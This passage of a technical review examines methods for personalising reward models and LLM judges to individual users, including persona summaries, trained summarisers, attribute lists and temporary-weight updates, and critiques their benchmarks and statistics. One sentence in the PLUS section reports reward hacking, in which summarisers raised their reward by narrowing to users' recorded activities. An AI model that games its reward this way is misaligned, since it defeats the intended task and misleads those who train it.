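The comparison is uneven because the reward models learned from tens of thousands of choices on the same platforms, including pairs that the filters removed from the benchmark, while the judge had only one user's history. But the result changes what the benchmark's scores mean. The last filter kept pairs that divided language models, on the assumption that they would also divide people. If people had split evenly on these pairs, a pooled model would have scored near 50%, but it predicted most of the choices. Arena users must therefore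 often agree about pairs that divide untuned models.

A prompted judge could therefore gain accuracy on this benchmark by learning from the examples what people on the platform generally like. This could account for some of SynthesizeMe's five-point gain on Arena over the judge without personal information. Testing the judge with another user's examples, as He and colleagues did, would separate this effect from learning the user's own preferences, but the SynthesizeMe paper doesn't include such a test.

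Adding personas to the fine-tuned reward model raised its accuracy to 72.2% on Arena and 64.0% on PRISM, but both gains are well within the margin of error. Personas may be able to add more than this, since only 18% of the Arena training examples came from users with enough data to have one. Still, a service that has many users' choices would gain far more from pooled training than from personas. Ryan and colleagues recommend SynthesizeMe mainly for prompted judges.

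### Training the model that writes the summary

SynthesizeMe's personas may have added little because the model that wrote them was not trained to pick out the details that predict a user's choices. PLUS provides that training. It is described in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) and trains two models together. A summariser with 3 billion parameters reads two to four of a user's comparisons and writes a summary of at most 50 or 100 words. A reward model with 0.5 or 3 billion parameters then reads the summary in its prompt and scores new answers.

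The summariser's reward depends on how well the reward model predicts the user's choice. If z is the summary and r(y | z) is the score of answer y given that summary, the reward is

log σ( r(chosen | z) − r(rejected | z) )

Suppose a summary about brevity leads the reward model to score the short carpet answer 1.5 points above the long one. The summary's reward is then log σ(1.5) = −0.20. A summary about cooking that leaves the two scores equal gets a reward of −0.69. Reinforcement learning therefore makes the summariser more likely to write summaries like the first. Training alternates between the two models, so the reward model also learns to interpret the summaries it receives.

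SynthesizeMe uses a user's held-out choices to select material for that user's prompt. PLUS trains its summariser on held-out choices from many users, so it doesn't have to use a new user's few comparisons to check that user's summary.

On synthetic users this worked well. The table gives the accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model in three tests. In the first, users valued either helpfulness or honesty, as in the experiment by Poddar and colleagues. In the second, they valued different subsets of four qualities. In the third, training users preferred to read about either cats or dogs, and test users about either rabbits or birds:

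| What the reward model received | Two kinds of user | Four qualities | New pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.1% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Past comparisons | 59.6% | 57.2% | 72.5% |
| Summary from an untrained summariser | 59.9% | 56.9% | 85.8% |
| Summary from PLUS | 69.4% | 62.1% | 93.7% |
| The user's true preference | 69.1% | 70.6% | 100% |

This is a fair test of a description, because the reward model in the second row was also trained to use the comparisons. Reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that read the comparisons directly reached only about 62% accuracy in the first test. General writing ability was not enough either, since accuracy on that test was 59.3% when GPT-4o wrote the summaries and a 3-billion-parameter reward model was trained on them.

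For a user who preferred cats, an untrained summariser wrongly wrote that the user liked short facts and disliked anecdotes, while the trained one wrote that the user was interested in cats and not in dogs. But in these tests users differed in one or a few ways that stayed the same throughout training, so the summariser could learn in advance which differences to look for.

A summary that predicts well may also be narrow. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the job as intended, in summarisers rewarded according to the probability of a correct prediction. Their summaries concentrated on users' recorded activities and left out subtler information from other sources. PLUS uses the same type of reward.

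#### Results on PRISM

Nam and colleagues also trained on 1,000 real users from PRISM. They tested the reward models on new conversations with the same users, and on 308 users who were absent from training:

| What the reward model received | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.8% | 62.9% |
| Nothing, but trained to estimate disagreement between users | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| Past comparisons | 60.1% | 60.6% |
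| Past comparisons, compressed into a vector | 60.4% | 59.1% |
| Summary from an untrained summariser | 61.3% | 62.3% |
| Summary from PLUS | 62.9% | 59.7% |
| The user's own ratings of what matters | 62.6% | 62.3% |

PLUS was the best method for known users but one of the worst for new ones, for whom both unpersonalised models beat it. With about 1,000 test comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the order within each column is uncertain. But the table contains no evidence that the trained summaries helped predict the choices of real people new to the system. Nam and colleagues blame the dataset's small size relative to the variety of its users.

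Despite this, they report that the summaries help larger models to personalise answers for the same new users. GPT-4o's answers with a summary beat its answers without one 72% of the time, and GPT-4.1's did 69% of the time. A reward model, rather than people, judged the answers, using each user's ratings of qualities such as creativity and factuality. In the table above, that kind of model predicted new users' choices slightly less well than a model with no information about them, so these win rates are weak evidence that the users would have preferred the personalised answers.

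When GPT-4o itself predicted new users' choices, a PLUS summary raised its accuracy from 65.9% to 72.1%. GPT-4.1 scored 74.35% both with and without the summary. As with the Gemini models on Arena, the more accurate model gained less from the summary.

Some of the personalised answers used the summary clumsily. For example, one user's summary mentioned autonomy, and for a question about the appeal of cats, a GPT model generated an answer saying that cats might suit someone who appreciates independence. The summary described the kind of answer the user liked, but the model treated it as a description of the user's character.

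### Choosing words from a fixed list

A single summary also assumes that a user wants the same thing whatever the subject. Yu, Xing and Xue (2026) reject this assumption in *EXACT*. In one of their examples, an annotator preferred numbered steps for a lasagne recipe but prose for advice on last-minute revision. The two choices could also reflect chance or some other quality of the answers, but they fit Puech and colleagues' finding that simulated students' preferences varied greatly from question to question.

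EXACT describes each past choice separately, using a fixed list of 42 attributes such as "concise", "formal", "empathetic" and "storyteller". For each comparison, it looks for the three attributes A that, when added to the question x, do most to make the chosen answer more probable than the rejected one:

log π(chosen | x, A) − log π(rejected | x, A)

Here π is the probability that an unmodified language model assigns to the answer. The method picks the best single attribute, then the best one to add to it, and then a third. This takes 123 trials, whereas testing every set of three would take 11,480. When a new question arrives, EXACT finds the most similar past question and adds that question's three attributes to the prompt.

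The attributes can't include an invented life story, and a user can check three words at a glance. But the method can only express what the list covers, and a taste for worked examples, for instance, has no entry of its own. EXACT also needs the probabilities of finished answers, so it doesn't work with models that only return text.

Yu and colleagues compared EXACT with the same language model with the user's past comparisons in its prompt. With EXACT, accuracy on PRISM rose from 57.2% to 66.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 59.3% to 65.9% for Gemma 2 9B, and from 54.8% to 66.4% for Qwen2.5 7B. On a dataset of people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy rose by 2.4 to 7.6 points. Gemini 3 Flash, which judged the written answers by each user's past choices, picked EXACT's output over the base model's 72% to 78% of the time.

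The gains on PRISM are large for real users' choices, but there are reasons for caution. Each run covered only ten users. On PRISM, each user had about 20 pairs, a fifth of them for testing, so a run had only about 40 test pairs. Averages from samples that small should vary by about 7 points from run to run, yet the standard deviations reported for EXACT on PRISM are all below 1 point, which is hard to explain.

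The researchers also split each user's pairs at random, although PRISM can contain several pairs for the same question. A test question could therefore appear among the user's past questions, and the search would then return attributes chosen for that question. Ryan and colleagues avoided this by testing on each user's later conversations.

Finally, EXACT uses only the most similar past question, so it never combines evidence from several choices. For one user in the summaries dataset, the search matched all ten test questions to two past ones. If people's choices match their taste about 80% of the time, one uncharacteristic choice could mislead the method on half of that user's questions. Yu and colleagues found that matching by question worked better than using one set of attributes for everything. A compromise would be to combine the choices from several similar questions, but the paper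 doesn't test this.

### Explaining failed drafts

Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning, the method of Cho and colleagues, adds the model's failed drafts to the prompt instead of a description of the user, each with an explanation of what went wrong. The model writes each explanation by comparing its draft with the user's own version of the same email, essay or article.

Cho and colleagues designed each stage to replace a stage of fine-tuning. Putting the user's texts in the prompt replaces training the model to imitate them. The failed drafts serve as rejected answers, and the explanations replace the preference training, such as DPO, that would normally teach the model how those drafts differ from the user's texts. The method adds to the prompt after each step rather than after a full pass through the texts, so that later drafts don't repeat errors the prompt already covers.

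This kind of explanation is easier to check than a persona. For example, anyone can compare the two texts to see whether the draft opened with a formal greeting and the user's email did not. But the explanation describes an error that one model made, so it may be less useful for a replacement model that makes different errors. All the extra work is done before a new request arrives, so answering the request takes no additional drafts.

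In the best case, an LLM judge preferred the results to those of the previous leading method 91.5% of the time. Cho and colleagues found that the drafts and explanations helped the model avoid its usual formal, heavily structured phrasing. The user's own text gives the model much more information than a choice between two answers, since every sentence shows how the user writes. If a user has only marked preferred answers, the model could still explain how its draft differs from an answer the user chose, but it would be guessing which differences mattered to the user.

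## Does the model register which answer the user preferred?

Personas, summaries and raw comparisons all depend on a model connecting each preference label with the right answer. The questions and answers in the prompt could improve predictions on their own, so better predictions don't prove that the model makes this connection. The most direct check is to reverse the labels and leave everything else unchanged. If a model predicted the short answer for the carpet user, reversing that user's three labels should make it predict the long one.

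Other checks change more than the labels. *APeB* replaced a user's whole history with another user's to find out whether models were relying on memorised links between queries and items. This changed the queries, items and choices together, so the drop in accuracy can't be attributed to any one of them. In the PersonalLLM experiment, the prompts that presented disliked answers as liked left out the answers the user had preferred, whereas a reversal keeps both the preferred and the disliked answers.

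Reversing the labels shouldn't always reverse the prediction, though. If the long answer about the carpet recommended bleach, which ruins wool, even a user who loves detail should reject it. The tester has to know what a user who made the opposite choices would want. That is possible with synthetic users, because their choices follow known rules.

### Reward models that kept their predictions

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published a reversal test of reward models trained to use comparisons. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, with four comparisons from a synthetic user in each prompt. The first of three datasets had the same two kinds of user as Poddar and colleagues' experiment, one valuing helpfulness and the other honesty. The second added a user who valued following instructions and one who valued truthfulness. The third had 120 users simulated as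 in PersonalLLM.

The researchers took pairs on which a model had predicted the user's choice correctly, reversed some or all of the four labels in its prompt, and measured how often the prediction changed. They call this share the flip rate. They kept a reversal only if some simulated user could have made the resulting choices and every such user would prefer the other answer to the new question. A model that used the labels perfectly would therefore have a flip rate of 100%. On average, these models changed 14.05% of their correct predictions.

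But the comparisons did affect the models. The table shows their accuracy on the two-user dataset, for pairs they had trained on and for new pairs:

| Model | Training pairs, no comparisons | Training pairs, with comparisons | New pairs, no comparisons | New pairs, with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 48.4% | 97.1% | 49.9% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.6% | 99.8% | 49.9% | 51.9% |

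With comparisons in the prompt, both models predicted almost every choice in the training data but did little better than guessing on new pairs.

Explaining the labels did not reliably help. The researchers retrained and retested Qwen with an instruction that defined "chosen" and "rejected" and directed the model to give higher scores to answers like the chosen ones. On the two-user dataset, the flip rate rose from 6.83% to 8.98%, and accuracy rose by 0.6 points. On the four-user dataset, the flip rate fell from 20.82% to 8.17%, and accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

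### How a model could learn the training answers without the labels

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions appeared in the history. A shortcut is a pattern that gives the right answer in training but doesn't hold elsewhere.

The design of the prompts could have let a model memorise which answer went with which combination of past questions. For each training example, the researchers drew four comparisons from a pool of 100 pairs. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose four pairs from 100, and the two-user dataset had only 7,516 training examples, so almost every example could have had its own combination.

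Suppose two training users ask about the carpet. The first user's prompt also contains questions on basil, the sky and wine, and this user wants the short answer about the carpet. The second user's prompt contains questions on cheese, tides and tents, and this user wants the long one. A model can get both right without using the preference labels, by remembering that basil goes with the short answer and tides with the long one. This memory doesn't help when a user asks about something else, such as a scratched table.

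The training accuracies fit this explanation. Without comparisons, neither model got above 50%, even on pairs it had trained on. This would happen if each pair appeared twice, once for each user, with opposite labels, because memorising the pair would then not help. Adding the past questions lets a model tell the two examples apart.

The models might instead have used the labels to identify the user and then memorised what each user chose for each training question. This would also produce near-perfect accuracy in training and poor accuracy on new pairs. But reversing the labels would then make the models identify the other user, which should change many of their predictions, even if they were no better than guesses. The low flip rate makes this explanation less likely.

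Identifying the user should have been easy. If the two users disagree on every pair, a single label is enough to distinguish them. Training and testing also drew their comparisons from the same pool of 100 pairs, so a model only had to learn which answer in each of those pairs was more honest. Judging the new answers was harder. When Nam and colleagues gave a model of the same size the user's true preference in a similar test, it predicted only 69.1% of the choices. So a model this small could use every label correctly and still make many mistakes.

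### What near-chance accuracy does to the flip rate

In the paper's appendix, the researchers describe the flips as coming from "evaluation" samples and list the flip rates beside test accuracy, so they appear to have measured the flips on new pairs. On the two-user dataset, the models were barely better than chance on such pairs. Many of their correct predictions must therefore have been lucky guesses, and there is no reason to expect those to change when the labels do.

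Suppose a model uses the labels correctly in a share q of cases. In the rest it makes a fixed guess that ignores them and is right half the time. Its accuracy is

q + (1 − q)/2

An accuracy of 53.3% gives a q of 6.7%. Only that 6.7% of predictions changes when the labels are reversed, and it makes up 12.5% of the correct predictions (6.7 divided by 53.3). The flip rate for this model was 6.83%, which corresponds to an accuracy of 51.8% by the same calculation. With 832 test examples, the margin of error is about 3 points, so the two accuracies are compatible.

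For two users with opposite tastes, the flip rate largely repeats what the accuracy already showed. Only the labels distinguish the two users, so a model that is right 53% of the time can't be making much use of them. The flip rate also shows that Qwen wasn't guessing afresh whenever the labels changed, which would have flipped about half of its predictions. It flipped about 7%, so the labels had almost no effect on its predictions.

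Wang and colleagues do not report a reversal test on the training pairs. It would be more revealing, because the models were right on at least 97% of those pairs and luck explains little of that. If reversing the labels rarely changed which answer the models chose, that would be strong evidence that they had memorised the answers. Wang and colleagues also count a change only when a different answer scores higher, so a reversal that cut one answer's lead from 2 points to 0.5 would count as no change, even though it would show that the labels had some influence.

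### Writing the comparisons into temporary weights

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training (P-TTT). It uses each comparison to make a small, temporary change to some of the model's weights, and the label sets the direction of the change. Because it changes weights, P-TTT is not in-context learning in the strict sense, but it needs much less computation than ordinary fine-tuning because it calculates the change with a simple formula during a single pass through the model.

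P-TTT adapts a matrix W in a standard component of the transformer, in one layer out of every six. W turns a list of internal numbers k into an output Wk. For each past comparison, P-TTT takes k at the last token of each answer, when the model has processed the question and the whole answer. This gives k⁺ for the chosen answer and k⁻ for the rejected one. The method also uses a direction v, derived from the part of the reward model that turns internal numbers into a score. Moving an output along v is meant to raise the answer's score.

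The chosen answer's output should lie further along v than the rejected answer's, so the loss is

L = −v · (W k⁺) + v · (W k⁻) = −v · W(k⁺ − k⁻)

The gradient of this loss with respect to W is −v(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ, a matrix that contains every product of an entry of v with an entry of k⁺ − k⁻. A step of size η against the gradient gives the update:

W_new = W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

After several comparisons, W has changed by η v sᵀ, where s is the sum of the differences k⁺ − k⁻. This shifts the output for a new answer with internal numbers k by η v (s · k). The answer's score rises if k resembles the internal numbers of the user's chosen answers more than those of the rejected ones, and falls if it resembles those of the rejected ones more.

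Reversing every label swaps k⁺ and k⁻ in every pair. The sum s becomes −s, so each change in score keeps its size and reverses its sign.

Suppose length, in hundreds of words, is the only internal number. The carpet user's chosen answers were shorter than the rejected ones by 3, 4 and 2, so s is −9. Let 0.1 stand for the combined effect of η and v on the score, and let the long answer to a new question have 100 words more than the short one. The comparisons then change the long answer's lead by 0.1 × −9 × 1 = −0.9, and reversed labels change it by +0.9. Whether the prediction changes depends on the lead before adaptation:

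| Long answer's lead before adaptation | Lead with the user's labels | Lead with reversed labels | Does the prediction change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.4 | 1.4 | Yes |
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.9 | No, it is the long answer both times |

Wang and colleagues prove that, for a model with a single adapted layer, reversing the preferences in the comparisons negates the change in the lead. This doesn't guarantee a different prediction, as the second row shows, because the comparisons must also outweigh any preference already in the shared weights.

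The calculation is nearly the same as in the single layer that Sun and colleagues analysed, but with a sum instead of an average. P-TTT applies it to features that a language model has learned from text, and training shapes those features. For each training example, the method makes the four updates, scores two answers to another question, and adjusts the shared weights to reduce the Bradley–Terry loss. Like FSPO, P-TTT is meta-learning over users, but its model doesn't have to learn what a label means.

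#### How well it worked

P-TTT changed 77.81% of its correct predictions after a reversal, on average, compared with 14.05% for models with the comparisons in the prompt. It also had the highest accuracy on new pairs in every test. Each cell in the table gives the result for Qwen2.5 0.5B, then for Llama 3.2 1B:

| How the model received the user's choices | Two users | Four users | PersonalLLM users |
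|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 49.9%, 49.9% | 58.4%, 58.5% | 48.8%, 50.0% |
| Comparisons in the prompt | 53.3%, 51.9% | 60.5%, 60.1% | 51.1%, 56.0% |
| Written summary (PLUS) | 51.8%, 51.4% | 58.9%, 58.7% | 50.7%, 50.8% |
| Compressed into a vector (variational preference learning) | 50.2%, 50.2% | 57.7%, 58.6% | 50.1%, 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning a few weights for each user (Meta Reward Modeling) | 69.6%, 70.7% | 59.4%, 62.3% | 58.2%, 57.4% |
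| Temporary weights (P-TTT) | 75.4%, 74.5% | 64.0%, 64.6% | 61.3%, 62.5% |

The accuracies are better evidence than the flip rate. The flip rate counts only predictions that were initially right, so a model that always switched its answer would score 100% no matter how often it had been wrong. P-TTT's update also responds to the labels by design. Its accuracy shows that this response is often right, though it still gets more than a third of the choices wrong on PersonalLLM users.

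Only P-TTT and Meta Reward Modeling did much better than chance on the two-user dataset. Both use the labels to calculate a change in the weights, while the other methods supply the labels as input and leave the model to learn how to use them. An experiment with Qwen also suggests that this difference matters. Accuracy on the two-user dataset fell from 75.4% to 50.1% when the researchers kept the temporary weights but updated them with an objective based on predicting the next token, and to 59.5% when they updated and applied the weights at every token instead of once per answer.

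The weak results for rival methods should be treated with some caution. Variational preference learning scored 50.2% in this comparison, but Poddar and colleagues reported 74.75% for it on two such users, with the even older GPT-2. PLUS scored about 51.5% here, but Nam and colleagues reported 69.4% in their own version of the test. The datasets differ in their details, and Wang and colleagues say they used the original code and followed the published advice on settings. Still, gaps this large suggest that some of these methods could have done better, perhaps including the one with comparisons in the prompt. But Nam and colleagues also found little benefit from comparisons in the prompt when they tested a model of this size on the same two kinds of user.

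The experiments also provide little evidence about new users. In the first two datasets, the same kinds of user appear in training and testing. The PersonalLLM test covers 100 familiar users and 20 new ones, but the paper reports only one accuracy figure for both groups combined. All the users are simulated and follow their rules without mistakes.

After the P-TTT update, the comparisons no longer need to be in the prompt, and leaving them out made scoring 1.70 to 1.83 times as fast. Keeping them in changed Qwen's accuracy by less than half a point. A service also wouldn't have to store a whole matrix for each user, since v is the same for everyone and the list s is enough to rebuild the change in each adapted layer. But like the vector methods, P-TTT stores what it learned about a user as numbers that people can't interpret.

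### Do language models use labels in other tasks?

Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether in-context learning depends on correct labels. They have mostly tested this on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six language models 16 labelled examples, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated ones usually lowered it more, by 3 to 16 points. Min, Lyu and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing a model what kind of text to expect, which labels are possible and what format to use.

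Correct labels matter more for learning a user's taste than for classifying reviews. A model that has learned from its training what a positive review looks like can recognise the task even if the labels are wrong, but its training didn't teach it whether this user prefers short answers.

Of the six models, MetaICL is the closest parallel to reward models trained on comparisons. It has 774 million parameters and was trained further to learn from examples. Random labels lowered its performance by only 0.1 to 0.9 points. Min and colleagues infer that this kind of training encourages a model to ignore the link between texts and labels and use simpler features of the prompt. Meta-learning can therefore teach a model to disregard labels when it can do well in training without them.

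Later work found that labels matter more than this. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) found that models were indifferent to labels in some settings but not in others. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, examined the probabilities models assigned as well as their accuracy. When a model given correct labels did better than guessing, switching to random labels almost always made its probabilities worse. The largest model they tested, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. They also showed that models could learn to tell which of two researchers had written a private message, a link that could not have been in the training data.

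Kossen and colleagues give several reasons why the earlier study might have missed the effect. It used a fixed number of examples and mostly smaller models, it did not examine probabilities, and on some tasks the models may have been close to guessing, where random labels make less difference. The last two reasons also apply to the reversal test by Wang and colleagues.

#### When the labels are reversed

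Unlike random labels, which remove information, reversed labels provide consistent information that contradicts what the model has learned. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reversed the example labels in several tasks, for example by labelling positive reviews as negative and negative ones as positive. If a model follows the reversed labels, its accuracy against the true ones should fall well below 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the examples. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion parameters, fell no lower than guessing would give.

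Training models to follow instructions made them less likely to follow reversed labels. Scored against the original labels, Google's PaLM models fell to as low as 31% accuracy, but versions with instruction training did not fall below chance. The same training also made them better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". It seems to have strengthened both their ability to learn from labels and their reliance on the labels' usual meanings.

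Small models can respond to reversed labels without following them reliably. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight correctly labelled film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct classified 92.5% of new ones correctly. With eight reversed labels, its accuracy was 47.4%, because about half its predictions followed the examples and half followed the labels' usual meaning. Kossen and colleagues also found that models given reversed labels improved up to a point and then stopped, and that extra instructions did not fix this. The instruction Wang and colleagues tried was similarly ineffective.

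Size alone doesn't explain the failures. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model tested, including some with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters, learned tasks with reversed labels when the prompt contained the information needed. GPT-2, which is smaller still, adapted well to familiar types of user in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, where the answers were short lists of numbers. The reward models tested by Wang and colleagues had to connect each label with a long passage and then work out which of the passage's qualities mattered, and either step could have caused the failures.

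Reversing the meaning of "positive" is also an odd request, unlike a preference for brevity. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a language model needed substantially more examples to adopt reversed sentiment labels than to adopt a persona. Results from film reviews may therefore underestimate how easily a model can pick up a user's taste. These results are most relevant when a user prefers answers that most people would consider worse.

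### Training that makes the labels necessary

Other trained models do seem to use a user's choices. FSPO's 3-billion-parameter model did well with users whose tastes in reviews were direct opposites, which would be hard without registering which examples each user had chosen. Jin and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning let small models use the feedback in their prompts. These results show that putting comparisons in the prompt can work, but they don't show how often a prediction changes when only the labels change.

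Several differences could explain why FSPO succeeded where the smaller reward models failed. FSPO's model was three to six times as large, and a positive review is easier to tell from a negative one than an honest answer is from a helpful one. Redrawing the comparisons during training also kept any one combination of past questions from identifying the right answer for long. Singh and colleagues chose their data with such shortcuts in mind, arguing from earlier meta-learning research that training tasks need enough structure to rule out shortcuts that fail on new tasks.

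Fine-tuning can also appear to solve the problem without teaching a model to use the prompt. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested models on a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the start, with "yes" and "no" swapped. Prompting alone did very poorly, while fine-tuning with examples in the prompt did much better. But the swap is the same for everyone, so the weights can store it, whereas users with different tastes need different answers from the same weights.

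A more direct safeguard would be to train on each prompt twice, once as it is and once with both the labels and the correct prediction reversed. The past questions and answers would be identical in both versions, so memorising them would not help. Wang and colleagues already produce such pairs of prompts for their test, but do not report training on them. A model trained this way would be a fairer comparison for P-TTT than the prompted models they used, because the training would reward the model for using the labels without changing how it receives them.

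This is harder to do with data from real people, since nobody knows what a person would have chosen next if their earlier choices had been the opposite. The closest substitute is to compare two people who judged the same pairs of answers and disagreed. Datasets such as Chatbot Arena rarely contain such pairs of people, so developers would need to have many people judge a shared set of answers.

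## Does the adaptation hold for real people and new conversations?

A model that interprets a user's labels correctly could still fail outside the conditions of its training. Suppose it has learned from the carpet user's three choices that this person likes short answers. If the user next asks how to hide a scratch on a table, the question is new but the topic is familiar. If the user asks about a blood test, the topic is new too, and the preference for short answers may not carry over. A new user may care about something that no training user did, such as humour when all of them cared about length. And if the training users were synthetic, real people may behave differently from all of them.

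Success at one of these four kinds of generalisation is weak evidence of success at another, and most studies test only one or two:

| Test | New questions | New topics | New kinds of user | From synthetic users to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSPO, Roleplay | Yes | No | New personas from the same procedure | No |
| FSPO, Reviews | Yes | No | New combinations of familiar tastes | No |
| Sun and colleagues, simulated users | Yes | No | Yes | No |
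| PLUS, pets | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| PLUS, PRISM | Yes | Not separately | People absent from training | No, trained on people |
| FSPO, trial with people | Yes | No | People absent from training | Yes |

SynthesizeMe is not in the table because it trains no weights, but Ryan and colleagues tested it on real people's later conversations. Trials in which people judge newly written answers are rare. FSPO had one, and so did PReF, which the next section covers.

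### FSPO's trial with people

Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people, split evenly across genders and continents, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant read nine questions with two answers apiece and picked the answer they preferred for each question. The FSPO model trained on Roleplay then used those choices to answer 11 more questions. Participants saw each of its answers beside one from another model, in random order, and chose the one they preferred.

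FSPO won 68.2% of the time against the original Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and 72.3% of the time against a version of that model fine-tuned to imitate answers from the training data. With synthetic users, FSPO beat the original model 82.6% of the time.

The researchers told the original model to write about 250 words, the average length of FSPO's answers, in plain paragraphs without headings or lists, so that FSPO couldn't win by writing more or formatting better. They also made sure that both models' answers offered the same number of viewpoints, because many people seemed to prefer direct answers and someone might like just one of several suggestions. But with these controls, the study didn't test adaptation to tastes in length or format, so the carpet user would have received about 250 words from either model.

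#### How strong is the statistical evidence?

Singh and colleagues report a p-value of 5.65 × 10⁻⁹, which is the probability of a result at least this good if FSPO were no better than the method it was compared with. The test must have counted individual judgements, because counting each participant once would give a much larger p-value, about 0.008 if 34 of 50 people favoured FSPO. With about 250 judgements, a 68% win rate gives a p-value of roughly the reported size.

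Judgements from the same person are not independent. A participant who likes FSPO's general manner will tend to pick it repeatedly, so five judgements from one person provide less evidence than one from each of five people. If the 250 judgements were independent, the margin of error would be about 6 points. The most cautious approach is to count each person only once, which widens the margin to about 13 points and puts the true win rate between 55% and 81%. FSPO is ahead in both cases, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The comparison also used a small set of questions, and another set might have given a different result.

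#### Was the advantage personal?

Neither of the models compared with FSPO was trained on the preference labels in FSPO's training data, and neither received the participant's comparisons. The trial therefore lacks the two most useful baselines, which are the original model with the comparisons in its prompt and the pooled IPO model. With synthetic users, the pooled model beat the original 72.4% of the time without any information about the individual user. Training on the preference labels could improve answers for everybody, and that alone could explain FSPO's 68.2% win rate with real people.

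Copying the style of its training data can't be the only reason FSPO won, because the imitation-trained model copied the same kind of answers and lost to FSPO slightly more often than the original model did. Unlike FSPO, the imitation-trained model hadn't learned from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers, which produced most of FSPO's improvement in simulation.

It is tempting to read the fall from 82.6% to 68.2% as the price of moving from synthetic users to people. Most of it could come from people's inconsistency instead. The repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implies that a choice matches a person's taste about 80% of the time. If FSPO's answer suits a person better in a share w of cases, it will then win

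0.8w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.6w

of that person's choices. With w at 82.6%, this comes to 69.6%, close to what the trial found. By this estimate, FSPO may have suited people about as well as it suited synthetic users. But the same formula gives 63.4% for the pooled model, and a margin of 6 points around 68.2% includes both figures. The trial is too small to tell whether the personal part of FSPO's gain survived.

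A simple control would have been to give the FSPO model another participant's nine choices, so that only the personalisation differed.

#### What the participants asked about

The training questions resembled requests for a recommendation, such as what to do over a weekend in San Francisco or which podcast to try. Singh and colleagues chose this kind of question partly because a model that reinforced someone's taste in travel would do less harm than one that reinforced their politics. People plausibly want different content in answers to such questions, so a model can usefully personalise them. The results may not carry over to requests to explain a contract or fix a program, where most of what makes an answer good is the same for everyone.

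The researchers also used each participant's age group, gender and continent to select questions, so FSPO could have inferred some of these facts from the questions alone, as it could with the synthetic users. FSPO received nine earlier questions in addition to the new one, which was all the baselines received.

Each person took part once and made the nine example choices immediately before the 11 test questions. Someone in the mood for adventurous suggestions during the first part was probably still in that mood during the second. The trial therefore doesn't show whether choices made today would improve an answer next month. Singh and colleagues call the study preliminary and ask for further tests with fewer controls.

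### FSPO on the PRISM data

In a second test on real choices, described in an appendix, the researchers applied FSPO to PRISM, the dataset of people's scores for models' replies. FSPO predicted the choices of people it had not trained on with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for pooled IPO.

If this result is sound, it is the strongest evidence that comparisons in the prompt can reveal a real person's tastes. But it is far higher than other results on the same dataset. The pooled model's 61.7% is typical, while EXACT's best result was 66.6%, and no method exceeded 64.0% on Ryan and colleagues' filtered benchmark. The paper describes the test in a single paragraph, which doesn't state the number of test users, the number of comparisons in the prompt, or how the researchers divided each person's pairs between the prompt and the test.

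That split could matter a great deal. Suppose a participant scored four replies to the same question, which makes six pairs. If the prompt shows that reply A beat reply B, then A has a two-thirds chance of also beating C, even without any information about the person or the text. If the prompt also shows that B beat C, then A must have beaten C, because all the labels come from one set of scores. A method that reads comparisons could exploit this, but a pooled model could not. Keeping all the pairs from a conversation on the same side of the split would prevent the problem, but the paper does not say whether the researchers did so.

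The PRISM test also trained on real people's choices, so it provides no evidence about whether training on synthetic users carries over to real people. It measured only prediction, and Singh and colleagues did not evaluate written answers on PRISM because participants' descriptions of themselves contain too little detail for an LLM judge to use.

### Why synthetic users may be easier than people

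Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish several ways a person's choices can be consistent. The person may choose the same way at different times, under different wordings of the task, or when the two answers swap places. They may also make choices that agree across different items involving the same value. These kinds of consistency fail for different reasons. Someone who changes their answer when the order changes may be paying too little attention, while someone who changes it a week later may have had no real preference.

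FSPO's synthetic users are consistent in two of these ways by design, because the researchers discarded pairs where the order of the answers changed the verdict and extended each persona until it determined the user's choices. All of a synthetic user's choices therefore follow from one unchanging description, written in words that a language model handles well. Real people don't choose from a written description, and a trial can't discard the pairs on which they hesitate.

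The gap in consistency appears with recent models too. In a revised version that uses Claude Opus 5.5, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) builds a simulation of each participant from an interview. The researchers ran the simulations twice and compared them with 200 participants who had answered the same questions two weeks apart:

| Test | Simulation gave the same answer | Person gave the same answer |
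|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, an American opinion survey | 96% | 80% |
| Big Five personality questions | 92% | 58% |
| Choices in economic games | 89% | 53% |

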